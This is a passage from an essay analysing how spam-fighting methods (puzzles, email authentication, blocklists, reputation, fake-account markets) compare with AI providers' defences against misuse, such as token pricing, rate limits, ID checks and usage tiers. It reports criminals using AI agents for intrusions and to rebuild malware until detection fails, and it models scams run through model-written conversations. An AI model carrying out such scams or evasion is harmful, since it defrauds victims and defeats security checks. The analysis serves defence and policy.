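This answers the complaint about honest senders, but only if the filter and reputation system are already very good. A mail service that can identify a spammer with 99% accuracy can just refuse the mail. The puzzles would mainly help with unfamiliar addresses, which a service might want neither to block nor to trust.

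Puzzles would also work only if nearly everyone adopted them at once. A mail service that required them would lose messages from senders who hadn't adopted them, and spammers could exploit any exceptions it made. In Microsoft's Penny Black system, a trusted server issued a ticket for each email. Liu pointed out that this could show Microsoft who was writing to whom, which its competitors were unlikely to accept. Clayton, in *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, recalls that Bill Gates was then promising a solution to spam within months. Filters were easier to adopt because any mail service could install one without waiting for the others.

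### What token prices do to bulk spam

A model provider doesn't have this adoption problem, because it can charge real money without anyone else's agreement, and nobody can use its model without an account or somebody else's API key.

If a spammer asks a model to write a different 300-token email for each recipient, a million emails need 300 million tokens. At $0.40 per million tokens, that would cost $120, about 15 times the revenue from a million of Storm's pharmacy emails. At $10 per million tokens, it would cost $3,000. With Storm's revenue, the spammer would make a profit only if the price were below $0.026 per million tokens, even with no other costs.

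But a spammer can send the same text to many recipients. If each text goes to 1,000 people, the cost at $0.40 per million tokens falls from $120 to 12 cents. The spammer could also ask the model for ten sentences with five interchangeable versions of each. Those 50 sentences take about 1,500 tokens, which cost less than a tenth of a cent, and can be combined into nearly 10 million different emails. The Storm botnet did something similar in 2008 without a language model, by filling templates with entries from word lists.

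Paying for unique text may also be worthwhile if it gets past more filters or persuades more people. In the Storm study, about 1 in 15,000 pharmacy emails sent to the researchers' Gmail test accounts reached the inbox. If better writing got 1 in 1,000 through, 15 times as many would reach Gmail inboxes, and sales would need to grow by about the same factor to cover the $120. Token prices therefore discourage wasteful spam more than effective spam.

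### Scams that need a conversation

Many frauds cost little to start and a lot to finish. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, built a model of this problem. Some people are viable targets, meaning that they will pay if the scammer pursues them, and the rest will not. Let d be the share who are viable, G the net gain from a viable target, and C the cost of pursuing someone who never pays. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if dG is greater than (1 − d)C, or equivalently if

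d > C/(G + C)

If 1 person in 100 is viable, the gain from a success must be more than 99 times the cost of a failure.

In the classic Nigerian scam, the first email offers a share of a fortune and costs almost nothing to send. Most of the work begins when somebody replies, because the scammer may have to write to them for weeks before learning whether they will pay. An absurd story saves the scammer time by putting off sceptical people before they reply. Herley found that 51% of the emails on a website that catalogues scam emails named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named a different West African country.

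A language model can take over a scammer's correspondence with victims. Suppose a victim is worth $2,000 and a failed conversation costs $20 in labour. The scammer makes money only if more than 1 in 101 of the people who reply will pay. If a model can hold the conversation in 50,000 tokens at $4 per million, the cost falls to 20 cents and the threshold to about 1 in 10,000. The scammer no longer needs to put off sceptics and can open with a believable story, which will draw in people who would have dismissed the old one.

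Scammers can also choose their targets by how promising they look. In one of Herley's examples, 1% of people are viable, a success earns nine times the cost of a failure, and the scammer can tell a viable person from a non-viable one 90% of the time. The most profitable strategy is to pursue 34% of the viable people and 1.3% of the others. If the cost fell to one-eleventh and everything else stayed the same, then by his formulas the scammer should pursue about 82% of the viable people and 18% of the others. There would be 2.4 times as many victims and 14 times as many people pursued in vain.

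Lower costs also help scammers keep going after a run of failures. If 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds, there is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 attempts all fail. A scammer who spent $20 on each attempt would then have lost $20,000 and may well give up, while one who spent 20 cents on each would have lost only $200.

A provider would have to charge 100 times as much to restore the old cost, or $400 per million tokens in this example, and honest customers would leave long before that. The scammer still has to get the money out of the victim's bank account, often with recruited accomplices, and a cheaper conversation does little to make that easier.

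### Cheaper intrusions

Skilled labour used to limit hacking in a similar way. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Individual criminals, an activist and a state spy each attacked many victims in campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) summarises the finding as existing kinds of attack becoming cheaper, rather than new kinds appearing.

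Several of the cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for access keys that programmers had left in the code. Another broke into a software company and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate then collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

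Defenders have also lost some of their ability to slow attackers down. When a security company learned to recognise a piece of malware, attackers used to need time to write a replacement. A Russian-speaking espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuild it until it went undetected. Anthropic concluded that AI had "inverted the cost back onto defenders", although it added that attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory".

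These were the most notable cases Anthropic had found, so they don't show how common such attacks are. But the profit formula suggests that cheaper attacks put smaller targets at risk. If an intrusion takes $10,000 of skilled work, a small firm that would yield $500 on average isn't worth attacking, but it becomes worth attacking if agents can do the work for $100. Unusual systems lose some protection too. Anthropic found that AI made obscure configurations easy to understand and exploit, whereas previously an attacker might have moved on to something more familiar.

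Token prices matter very little to this kind of criminal. One group in the report stole about 26 gigabytes of data from a single company and sought a ransom of between $1.5 million and $2.5 million. For each of four kinds of misuse, the table shows the token price at which the cost of tokens would equal the expected revenue. The first row uses Storm's revenue and the fourth uses the $1.5 million ransom figure, but the success rates and token counts in the last two rows are assumptions for illustration.

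| Misuse | Expected takings | Tokens needed | Break-even price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy spam, new text for each recipient | $7.86 per million emails | 300 million | $0.026 |
| Pharmacy spam, new text for every 1,000 recipients | $7.86 per million emails | 300,000 | $26 |
| Scam conversation; 1 target in 1,000 pays $5,000 | $5 per target | 50,000 | $100 |
| Data theft; 1 target in 100 pays $1.5 million | $15,000 per target | 100 million | $150 |

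Even these figures hold only if the abuser pays the bill. The activist in Anthropic's report ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, so a higher price would have raised only the key owners' bills. Hijacked computers would have weakened email puzzles in the same way.

### What rate limits add

Abusers can get around a rate limit by opening more accounts, so how much the limit raises their costs depends on the price of an account. If an account costs A and can make n requests before the provider closes it, each request costs A/n on top of the price of tokens. Accounts that cost $1 and last for 1,000 requests add $1,000 per million requests.

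A provider's rate limit would ruin a spammer who needed one request per email, but it wouldn't affect one who gets a template from a single request and sends the emails through a botnet, because the limit applies to requests rather than emails sent. Rate limits are better suited to misuse that needs the model continuously, such as reselling access, keeping up thousands of scam conversations, or distillation.

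Even then, the added cost may be small. Suppose a company wants 10 million answers to train its own model, and each account is limited to 1,000 requests a day. The company needs 100 accounts for 100 days. At $5 per account, that is $500, which is trivial for a company that can afford to train a large model. The delay is more useful, because it gives the provider more than three months to notice that the accounts are sending similar requests.

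An intruder may need far less time. In one ShinyHunters case, attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A limit low enough to stretch such an attack to several days would probably make the model useless to a software company whose agents work through the night. Laurie and Clayton found the same problem in email, where the heaviest honest users sent too much for a single limit to separate them from spammers. A provider can at least set low limits for new accounts and raise them later, much as Liu and Camp proposed for puzzles. It can do this without the cooperation of other companies.

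Prices and limits are therefore worth using against abuse that earns very little per request, such as writing a separate advertisement for every stranger on a list or reselling cheap access at a thin margin. They are unlikely to deter a fraudster who expects thousands of dollars from one victim, and even less likely to deter an extortionist, unless the provider sets them at a level most honest customers would not accept.

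## Authentication and identity checks

Banning accounts and limiting new ones both depend on knowing who sent a message or request. Email originally had no way to verify the sender, and engineers added one in three parts between about 2003 and 2012.

### One forged email, three checks

Suppose a fraudster wants to send an email that appears to come from billing@bank.example. He owns the domain mailer.example and runs a mail server there. He puts the bank's address in the "From" line, which the victim will see, and uses an address at mailer.example as the return address, which the victim probably won't see.

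The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) checks the return address. The owner of a domain publishes a list of the machines that may send its mail, in the same public directory that holds the names of its receiving servers. The recipient's server looks up the list for the domain in the return address and checks whether the connecting machine is on it. The fraudster's email passes because he used his own domain in the return address and listed his own server. It would fail if he had used the bank's domain.

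DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) checks the message itself. The sending server hashes the text and selected headers, signs the hash with a private key, and adds the signature and the signing domain's name to the message. The recipient's server fetches that domain's public key from the directory. If the signature is valid, the domain signed the message and nobody has altered the signed parts since. The fraudster doesn't have the bank's private key, but he can sign as mailer.example, and the email passes again.

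Both checks have confirmed that the email comes from mailer.example, but the victim sees a bank's name in the "From" line. Under the third standard, Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC), an email passes only if it has passed SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line. This email fails because the domains don't match.

The recipient's server then looks up what the bank wants done with such mail. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, published by the IETF, which sets internet standards, lets a domain's owner state a preference for handling failures and ask for reports about the use of its name. The owner can choose "reject", "quarantine" (usually the spam folder) or "none". If the bank has chosen "none", it may get a report, but the forged email may still reach the inbox.

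Many domain owners leave their DMARC policy at "none" because the stricter settings can block honest mail. A forwarded email arrives from a machine that isn't on the original domain's SPF list, and a mailing list that adds a footer breaks the DKIM signature. When Yahoo switched its own domain to "reject" in 2014, other mail services began refusing messages that Yahoo's users had posted to mailing lists. DMARC only joined the IETF's standards track on May 20, 2026, as *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) reports.

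### Spam that passes every check

The fraudster then registers bank-billing.example and sets up SPF, DKIM and DMARC for it, which costs a few dollars. His email now passes all three checks because it does come from the domain it names.

Spammers can pass authentication by using their own domains. In 2004, when SPF was new, the email security company CipherTrust found that more spam than legitimate mail was passing it. Spammers don't always need their own domains, either. In 2025, they sent invitations through OpenAI's sign-up process, and authentication could not have exposed these because they came from OpenAI's own platform.

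Authentication did give mail services a stable name for each sender. They had previously judged senders mostly by the sending machine's IP address, which a botnet can change thousands of times a day and which honest senders often share. A domain keeps its name when it moves to new machines, and DKIM stops strangers from signing with it. A mail service can therefore build a reputation for each domain and be wary of those it has only recently seen. Authentication also makes it much harder to forge the exact address of a bank with a strict DMARC policy, although it doesn't stop lookalike addresses.

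### The rules for bulk senders

Email authentication was largely voluntary until February 2024, when Gmail and Yahoo made it a condition of delivery for bulk senders. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Red Sift's *Gmail's enforcement ramps up* (2025) summarises the conditions, which include SPF, DKIM, a matching "From" domain under DMARC, one-click unsubscribing, and a spam rate below 0.3%. A DMARC policy of "none" is enough. Yahoo set very similar conditions but did not publish a volume threshold.

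The spam rate is the hardest of these for a spammer to meet, because it depends on recipients. If 5,000 messages reach the inbox, 15 spam reports are enough to hit the limit. Google says that anyone who crosses the volume threshold even once is permanently a bulk sender. But the rules cover only mail to personal Gmail accounts, not to the business accounts that Google hosts, and a spammer can stay below the threshold by spreading messages over many domains.

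Microsoft followed in May 2025 for its consumer services, such as Outlook.com and Hotmail. It requires all three standards from domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day. It had planned to put failing mail in the junk folder at first, but decided to reject it outright. In November 2025 Gmail increased its own temporary and permanent rejections. Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) points out that Gmail changed only the enforcement, not the requirements.

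Authentication requirements greatly reduced unauthenticated mail, but their effect on spam is much harder to see. Google began asking all senders for some form of authentication in 2022, and reported that its users then received 75% fewer unauthenticated messages. After the 2024 rules, it reported a further 65% drop, or 265 billion fewer such messages that year. Kaspersky's estimate of spam's share of all email fell by only about two percentage points from 2024 to 2025. That estimate doesn't come from Gmail, so the comparison is rough, but such a small fall is what one would expect if most spammers simply authenticated their mail.

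### What each identity check proves

An API key ties each request to an account but reveals little about who is using it, so providers add further checks.

| Check | What it proves | Cost to an honest customer | How an abuser can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | Whoever sent the request has the key | Keeping the key secret | Steal or borrow a key |
| Payment card | A bank accepted a charge | Needing a card that the provider takes | Use a stolen or prepaid card |
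| Phone number | Someone could read a message sent to it | A minute, and some privacy | Rent a number briefly |
| Verified organisation | A registered business exists and the applicant seems to represent it | Paperwork and waiting | Set up a shell company or misuse a real one's details |
| Government ID with selfie | A person who looks like the photo took part in the check | Handing over a document and a face scan | Pay someone else to do the check, or use a forgery |
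| End-user identifier | The business customer says these requests come from one user | Some programming | Invent identifiers, or open new accounts with the business |

The first five checks describe the account holder at a particular moment. A person can pass an ID check and then hand the account to somebody else, leaving the provider with a verified name that is not the name of the person using the account. Anthropic forbids customers to share keys or accounts and holds them responsible for everything that happens under their account, but this doesn't establish who sent a particular request.

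A company that builds a homework app on a model API may have a million users behind a single key. OpenAI and Anthropic both let the company label each request with an end-user identifier, a code that stands for one user and is preferably a hash or random string that doesn't reveal the user's name. If one user tries to write malware, the provider can ask the company to remove that user, or block the code, without cutting off everyone else. This depends on the company being honest, because a dishonest reseller can give each request a new code and the provider has no independent way to check.

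Stronger checks raise the price of an account. The company in the earlier example, which wanted 10 million answers, paid $5 for each of its 100 accounts. If every account needs a different person with a passport, and each person wants $50, the bill is $5,000. That is still trivial for a company that trains large models, but it now has to recruit 100 people, any of whom might reveal the scheme, and 100 face scans from the same room would look suspicious. Someone who needs only one account would pay $45 more.

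### What the providers ask for

OpenAI introduced ID checks for organisations in April 2025. Verification unlocked its more advanced models, and one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI has since tightened the limit to one account or organisation per person, and further attempts may lead to blocked access, according to its *API Organization Verification*. Some products also require a business check, in which OpenAI may compare the company's details with official registration or tax records.

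A customer who fails OpenAI's identity check can keep using whatever they could use before, but OpenAI's staff can't override the result manually, and the company won't explain a decision further. Passing doesn't guarantee access. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a post on the company's developer forum, a customer complained that the identity-checking firm Persona had accepted their documents in August 2025 but OpenAI still refused them access. OpenAI can also ask individual users for a government ID, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* rules out exceptions.

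Google relies more on existing accounts. A developer creates a Gemini API key from a Google account and needs a billing account for paid use, so Google's identity checks depend largely on payment details and billing history.

Anthropic began checking identities in April 2026. A change to its privacy policy in June drew wider attention because it mentioned passports, selfies and facial geometry templates (measurements of a face that software can compare). According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesperson said the checks applied to a small subset of users whose accounts had been flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* adds that the revised policy left out business and API customers, which was a considerable gap for a defence against API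 abuse.

Anthropic has since added a check for organisations. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks them for a legal name, an address, a registration number and their representative's ID. Verification prompts can appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities or during routine checks. Persona collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can look at them when needed, for instance to review an appeal.

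### Nationality and the Russian passports

In June 2026, US export controls barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The ban covered people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A card or phone number shows a country at most, and many people live in a country where they aren't citizens. Dean Ball, a former White House official, told Anthropic's users to "expect to have to prove your citizenship", as AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported. The government lifted the order before users had to do so.

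In October, Russian passport holders began to complain that Anthropic had banned them right after they uploaded their passports. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a paying customer living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is available. Users in Georgia and Armenia reported similar bans. One of them published a letter from Anthropic, which said, without specifying what he had done, that automated systems had found many signals of policy violations and that staff had reviewed them.

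Anthropic's published rules concern location and ownership, not citizenship. Its list of supported countries omits Russia and China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* also excludes organisations more than 50% owned by companies from unsupported regions, wherever the organisations operate. In June an Anthropic page listed "account creation from an unsupported location" as a possible reason for a ban after verification, but later versions of the page were less specific.

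It isn't clear that the passports caused the bans. People whose checks went smoothly have little reason to post about it, and some of those who complained may have opened their accounts from Russia or through a reseller. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) says that Anthropic has not confirmed any link with nationality. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) found users with Chinese passports who had kept their access, and one who said he passed a check on October 31 and lost his account after a second on November 12. Anthropic had published no totals for checks or closures by then, so nobody outside the company can say how common these cases are.

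If Anthropic does treat a Russian passport as evidence that somebody is in Russia, it is using the wrong document, because a passport proves citizenship. A residence permit, which OpenAI accepts for its own checks, would be much better evidence of where someone lives. Anthropic could also tell people which rule it believes they broke. Companies often avoid this because it helps abusers adapt, but an honest customer in Auckland can't appeal effectively without knowing what to disprove.

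### Privacy, exclusion and anonymous credentials

Even an identity check that makes no mistakes collects sensitive data from many innocent people. If 1 customer in 10,000 is abusive, a provider that checks everybody takes documents from 9,999 honest customers for each abuser. A stolen face scan can't be replaced as easily as a stolen password. Geudens (2026) argues in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age* that compulsory checks create stores of data that feed identity theft. His main example, a theft of data on 1.2 million people from a contractor for Belgian recycling centres, had little to do with ID checks. Discord, a chat service, is a more relevant example. It said in October 2025 that hackers might have obtained about 70,000 users' ID photos through a contractor. Many of those users had sent their IDs to appeal a decision about their age.

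Anthropic says it asks for the minimum information, doesn't train models on the data, and limits by contract what Persona may do with it. These precautions are reasonable, but they don't stop a breach. Checking fewer people does more to limit the damage, which is a reason to check only customers who have been flagged or who want a dangerous capability.

The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official ID, so they can't pass an identity check. Few of them are likely to be API customers today, but the checks also exclude people whose ID has expired or was issued by a government that isn't on the accepted list. Dissidents with valid passports may also have good reasons not to upload them.

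Cryptographers have a partial answer to the privacy problem, which is to prove one fact about a person without revealing the rest. The simplest version uses blind signatures, invented by David Chaum in the early 1980s. Suppose a trusted issuer, such as a government office, checks somebody's passport. The person's phone then picks a random number m to serve as an account name at one model provider. It disguises m with a second random number r and sends it to the issuer, which signs it without being able to read it. The phone then removes the disguise:

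phone sends m × rᵉ → issuer returns mᵈ × r → phone divides by r to get mᵈ

Here e is public, d is the issuer's secret, and everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by a public number n. If n = 33, e = 3, d = 7, m = 3 and r = 2, the phone sends 24, the issuer returns 18, and the phone halves it to get 9. The provider checks that 9³ = 729 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 33, so it knows the issuer signed 3. The issuer saw only 24 and 18, and cannot connect them to the account. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and extra safeguards.

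If the issuer keeps a separate signing key for each provider and uses it to sign only once per person, nobody can get a second account name at the same provider. A ban then holds even though the provider never learns whom it has banned. The issuer could use other keys to certify that somebody is over 18 or lives in a supported country. In 2024, researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities proposed "personhood credentials" along these lines, to show that an account belongs to a real and distinct person.

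People could still sell or lend an anonymous credential, just as they can a verified account. A provider that found a customer working on a pathogen would also have no name to give the police, and Greenblatt's plan for biology depends on being able to give one. Anonymous credentials therefore seem suitable for ordinary access but not for the most dangerous tools.

They are also some way from use. By the end of 2026, EU countries are due to offer their citizens digital identity wallets, which can disclose a single fact from a document. But OpenAI and Anthropic accept only physical identity documents, probably because a camera can't easily tell a genuine digital licence from a picture of one. To accept a wallet, a provider would have to check its cryptographic signature instead of relying on a camera image.

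### Legal duties to identify customers

Since January 2023, Chinese law has required services that generate text, images or sound to verify users' real identities, for example by phone number or ID number, before letting them publish anything through the service.

Western governments have mostly focused on the computers used to train models. Researchers have proposed requiring cloud companies to "know their customers", as banks do, when they rent out computing power for advanced AI. The US Commerce Department drafted such a rule in January 2024 but had not made it binding by the end of 2025. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large model. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to chips that foreigners use over the internet.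 To comply, cloud companies would almost certainly have to identify their customers.

Duties that apply to the use of a model are rarer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the main European, American and British thresholds for AI regulation and found that all of them depend on training compute and none imposes duties on use. He thinks customer checks would be harder to apply to use than to training, because training involves a few large, identifiable customers with long jobs, while an API receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes more on privacy. The first difficulty seems manageable for direct customers, since a provider can check each account once instead of checking every request. It is much more serious when the account belongs to an app with a million users.

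The GUARD Act, a US Senate bill introduced in October 2025, would require chatbot companies to verify every user's age. A provider could in principle do this without learning the user's name.

Export controls may have more effect than any of these bills. The June order contained no procedure for checking identity, but a provider that wanted to keep serving Americans would have needed one. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to consider controls on the nationality of their AI users. It also warned that a business could break such an order if a foreign employee used an internal tool that passed requests to the restricted model. The business customer would therefore have to check its own staff, and the provider would have to trust the customer's results.

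## Reputation, bans and graded access

Once a mail service or model provider has a stable identifier for someone, it can track their behavior and treat their next message or request accordingly.

### How a receiving server checks a blocklist

The simplest record of past behavior is a list of machines that have sent spam. *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010) recounts that the software engineers Dave Rand and Paul Vixie began keeping one for themselves in 1997, and other network managers soon wanted it. Rand and Vixie then published it through the Domain Name System, the directory that mail servers already used to find each other.

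Suppose a machine with the address 192.0.2.99 connects to a mail server that uses a blocklist called bad.example.com. The server reverses the four numbers, adds the name of the list, and looks up 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com. If it finds no record, the machine is not on the list. If it gets an answer, by convention 127.0.0.2, it can refuse the connection before receiving any of the message. A second record can give the reason for the listing, and servers often include that text in the refusal so that an honest sender learns what went wrong. Some servers instead count a listing toward an overall spam score.

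Anyone who uses a blocklist lets an outside operator influence which mail their server accepts. Levine notes that some operators closed their lists by adding every address on the internet, which could make servers still using those lists refuse all mail. To guard against this, a working list must always contain the test address 127.0.0.2 and never contain 127.0.0.1, and Levine advises mail servers to check both periodically.

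### How Gmail scored senders

A blocklist sorts machines into two groups, but Gmail gave each sending domain a reputation score from 0 to 100, as Taylor (2006) described in *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service*. The score was roughly the percentage of the domain's mail that wasn't spam, so a domain with 9,000 good messages and 1,000 spam messages would have scored about 90. Gmail calculated it from how its filters had classified the domain's earlier messages and how often users had clicked "Report Spam" or "Not Spam".

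*Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007), a mailing-list summary of Taylor's paper, explains how Gmail used the score. Gmail classified mail as spam if its domain scored below a low threshold, such as 5, and as legitimate if the domain scored above a high one, such as 80. It sent everything in between to a content filter. Most domains scored near one end or the other, so the score alone was enough in most cases. eBay scored 98.2, high enough for Gmail to accept its mail automatically.

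The method depends on authentication. Gmail could authenticate about 74% of legitimate messages but only about 40% of spam. To reach those rates, it had to guess which machines belonged to domains that hadn't published a list of them.

A reputation system also depends on users reporting spam, and many never do. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen warn in *The War Against Spam* that if fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, a carelessly designed system could learn to treat it as legitimate because the rest didn't report it. They also found spammers opening thousands of accounts at reputable free mail services so that their messages would benefit from the services' reputations. A stolen API key is attractive for the same reason, as it gives the thief the benefit of the owner's record.

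### New senders and certified senders

Mail services distrust new domains, which have no record. Word to the Wise, an email delivery consultancy, says domains less than 30 days old have very bad reputations because spammers use so many of them. A company that has annoyed its customers therefore can't escape the consequences by changing its domain. Mail services also limit how much an unfamiliar sender can deliver while they work out whether it is a spammer. According to Word to the Wise, some put part of the sender's mail in the spam folder and watch whether recipients move it out.

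Honest senders respond by building up their volume slowly. Suppose a mail service accepts 500 messages from a new domain on the first day and doubles the limit each day as long as few people complain. By the eleventh day, an honest company can send over 500,000 messages daily. If recipients expose a spammer after three days, the spammer has sent 3,500 messages, which would have earned about three cents at the rate of Storm's pharmacy emails, far less than the domain cost.

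Allowlists can shorten the wait. They work like blocklists, except that a server accepts mail from the listed senders. Some return a reputation score for a domain, and a related system called Vouch By Reference lets a certifier vouch for a sender. A score based on past mail isn't available until a company has sent some, but a certifier can examine the company's business and mailing practices before it has sent anything to a particular mail service.

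Paid schemes of this kind were controversial. In 2007 five of the largest American internet providers planned to charge businesses for guaranteed delivery. *Email blackmail is unnecessary* (Buchheit, 2007), by the creator of Gmail, replied that a good reputation system could deliver honest bulk mail without penalising charities, mailing lists and startups that couldn't pay. eBay's score supports this argument for established senders, but the argument is less convincing for startups, which have no past mail to score and must wait or find somebody to vouch for them.

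### Why newcomers get less trust

A bad reputation only hurts people who can't switch to a new identity. Ford and Strauss (2008) argue that disposable identities, more than anonymity itself, are the usual cause of bad behaviour online. A spammer banned from a free mail service can open another account. They proposed "pseudonym parties", events where each person attending would receive exactly one pseudonym.

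*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models what happens when new names are free. Many players meet at random and can either cooperate or cheat, and anyone can change their name at any time. If newcomers were treated as well as players with good records, a player could cheat, keep the profit, change names and cheat again. Cooperation survives if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players for a while.

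Suppose good standing is worth $10 a day and cheating once brings in $50. If a newcomer has to wait more than five days for good standing, cheating and starting again loses money. But every honest newcomer also gives up more than $50. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation, as long as players can change identities and occasionally make mistakes. A service that wants to treat newcomers better has to make identities harder to replace. It could charge an entry fee, though that would keep out honest people for whom access is worth less than the fee.

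In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur showed that without a central authority, one person can always pretend to be many, except under unrealistic assumptions such as everybody having about the same resources. For example, if each identity has to solve a puzzle, somebody with a hundred computers can maintain a hundred identities.

A model provider is a central authority over its own accounts, so Douceur's result does not rule out its preventing Sybil attacks. But it would have to ensure that each person gets only one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for doing so, and that in practice somebody has to check people manually or in person. The provider would also have to detect and revoke lost or stolen identities. Today's identity checks only partly meet these requirements.

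### When it pays to come back after a ban

Getting banned and opening a new account is profitable if

n × v > A

where n is the number of requests the provider serves before it bans the account, v is what the abuser earns from each request after paying for the tokens, and A is the price of a new account, including the cost of getting past any checks. The provider can try to change all three. Faster detection and low limits reduce n, sending suspicious requests to a weaker model reduces v, and identity checks raise A.

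Suppose a reseller makes a profit of a tenth of a cent per request, and a new account costs $5. The account has to last for 5,000 requests to break even. If the provider limits new accounts to 1,000 requests a day, it has five days to find the account before the reseller recovers the $5. Without a limit, the reseller's software might make 5,000 requests in an hour, and the provider would probably be too late.

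Bans are much weaker against people who earn more per request. In the earlier example, a scam conversation brings in $5 on average and uses 20 cents of tokens, so two conversations more than pay for a $5 account. Even a $500 account price would hardly deter an extortionist who expects $15,000 from each target.

### What fake accounts cost

The best evidence on account prices comes from Twitter. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought about 120,000 fake accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was four cents. Merchants delivered 70% of orders within a day and registered the accounts through machines in 164 countries so that Twitter could not block them all by address.

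The researchers also recorded how much each check added to the price. They had permission to buy only Twitter accounts, so the other prices in the table are advertised ones, and some of those offers may have been scams.

| Account | Price |
|---|---|
| Hotmail | $0.004–0.03 |
| Twitter, no confirmed email address | $0.03 |
| Twitter, confirmed email address | $0.047 |
| Facebook, no phone check | $0.10 |
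| Facebook, phone check passed | $0.45–1.50 |

Requiring a confirmed email address added less than two cents to the price of a fake account, because merchants could buy addresses cheaply. Requiring a phone number added more, but numbers are now cheap in many countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for passing a text-message check in the year to July 2025. They ranged from $0.08 in Russia to $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and photo ID rules apply, and the US average was $0.26. A provider that accepts numbers from any country therefore gets little benefit from Japan's rules, since an abuser can buy a number from a cheaper country.

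At Storm's earnings per message, a one-cent Hotmail account would have to send about 1,300 emails to pay for itself. Adding a 26-cent phone check would raise that to about 34,000, which is a serious obstacle for a spammer. The same check would not deter the scammer who earns almost $5 per conversation.

A waiting period gives limited protection against merchants who sell accounts. Merchants kept accounts for a median of 31 days before selling them, and one sold accounts that were typically almost a year old. They advertised "pre-aged" accounts as a premium product because Twitter required stronger evidence before disabling an old account. Twitter detected only 8% of the accounts that the researchers bought and left unused. A merchant can evidently age thousands of accounts at once, so a provider should base trust on what an account has done and give little weight to its age.

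Even a mass ban had only a brief effect. Thomas and colleagues built a classifier from patterns in the merchants' registrations, and Twitter used it to disable an estimated 95% of the merchants' accounts. Of the accounts the researchers bought immediately afterwards, 90% were already disabled. Two weeks later that had fallen to 54%, and prices had not risen appreciably. The researchers concluded that Twitter needed to catch fake accounts at registration and make new ones more expensive.

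### Usage tiers as a form of dues

Model providers typically start new API accounts in a usage tier with low limits, then raise the limits as the customer builds up a history of payments. These limits work like the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model. They slow down anyone who needs a large volume from each account, but they also hold back honest newcomers.

But past payment is weaker evidence of good conduct than an email reputation. Gmail's score reflected whether recipients wanted a sender's mail, while a payment history shows only that somebody paid the bill, which a profitable scammer will do every month. The money isn't a real entry fee either, because it buys tokens that the scammer needs anyway. If an account has to spend $500 to reach a higher tier and the scammer uses all $500 of tokens on victims, the requirement delays the scammer but adds no expense.

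A refundable deposit that the provider kept after a ban would be a stronger deterrent. But it would also take money from customers the provider banned by mistake, and give the provider a reason to delay admitting the mistake. A better option is to base an account's tier on its record of flags and completed reviews as well as its payments.

None of this helps much against someone who splits the work among many accounts or needs only a few answers. Ansari examined twenty ways to govern the use of AI models and found commercial technology in production for fifteen. But the technology is ready only for use against users of low to medium capability, and only if the company running the model cooperates.

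### Trusted access to the strongest models

For the most dangerous capabilities, some providers have reversed the usual order by requiring people to earn trust before they can use the full model. Ordinary customers get a restricted one. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* notes that Anthropic announced such a programme, Project Glasswing, on April 7, 2026. It gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for a wide release. About 40 organisations were getting access that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

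OpenAI began more openly, but its filters couldn't reliably tell defenders from attackers and so obstructed legitimate security work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes how the company tried to solve this in February by verifying users and then relaxing some of the filters for them.

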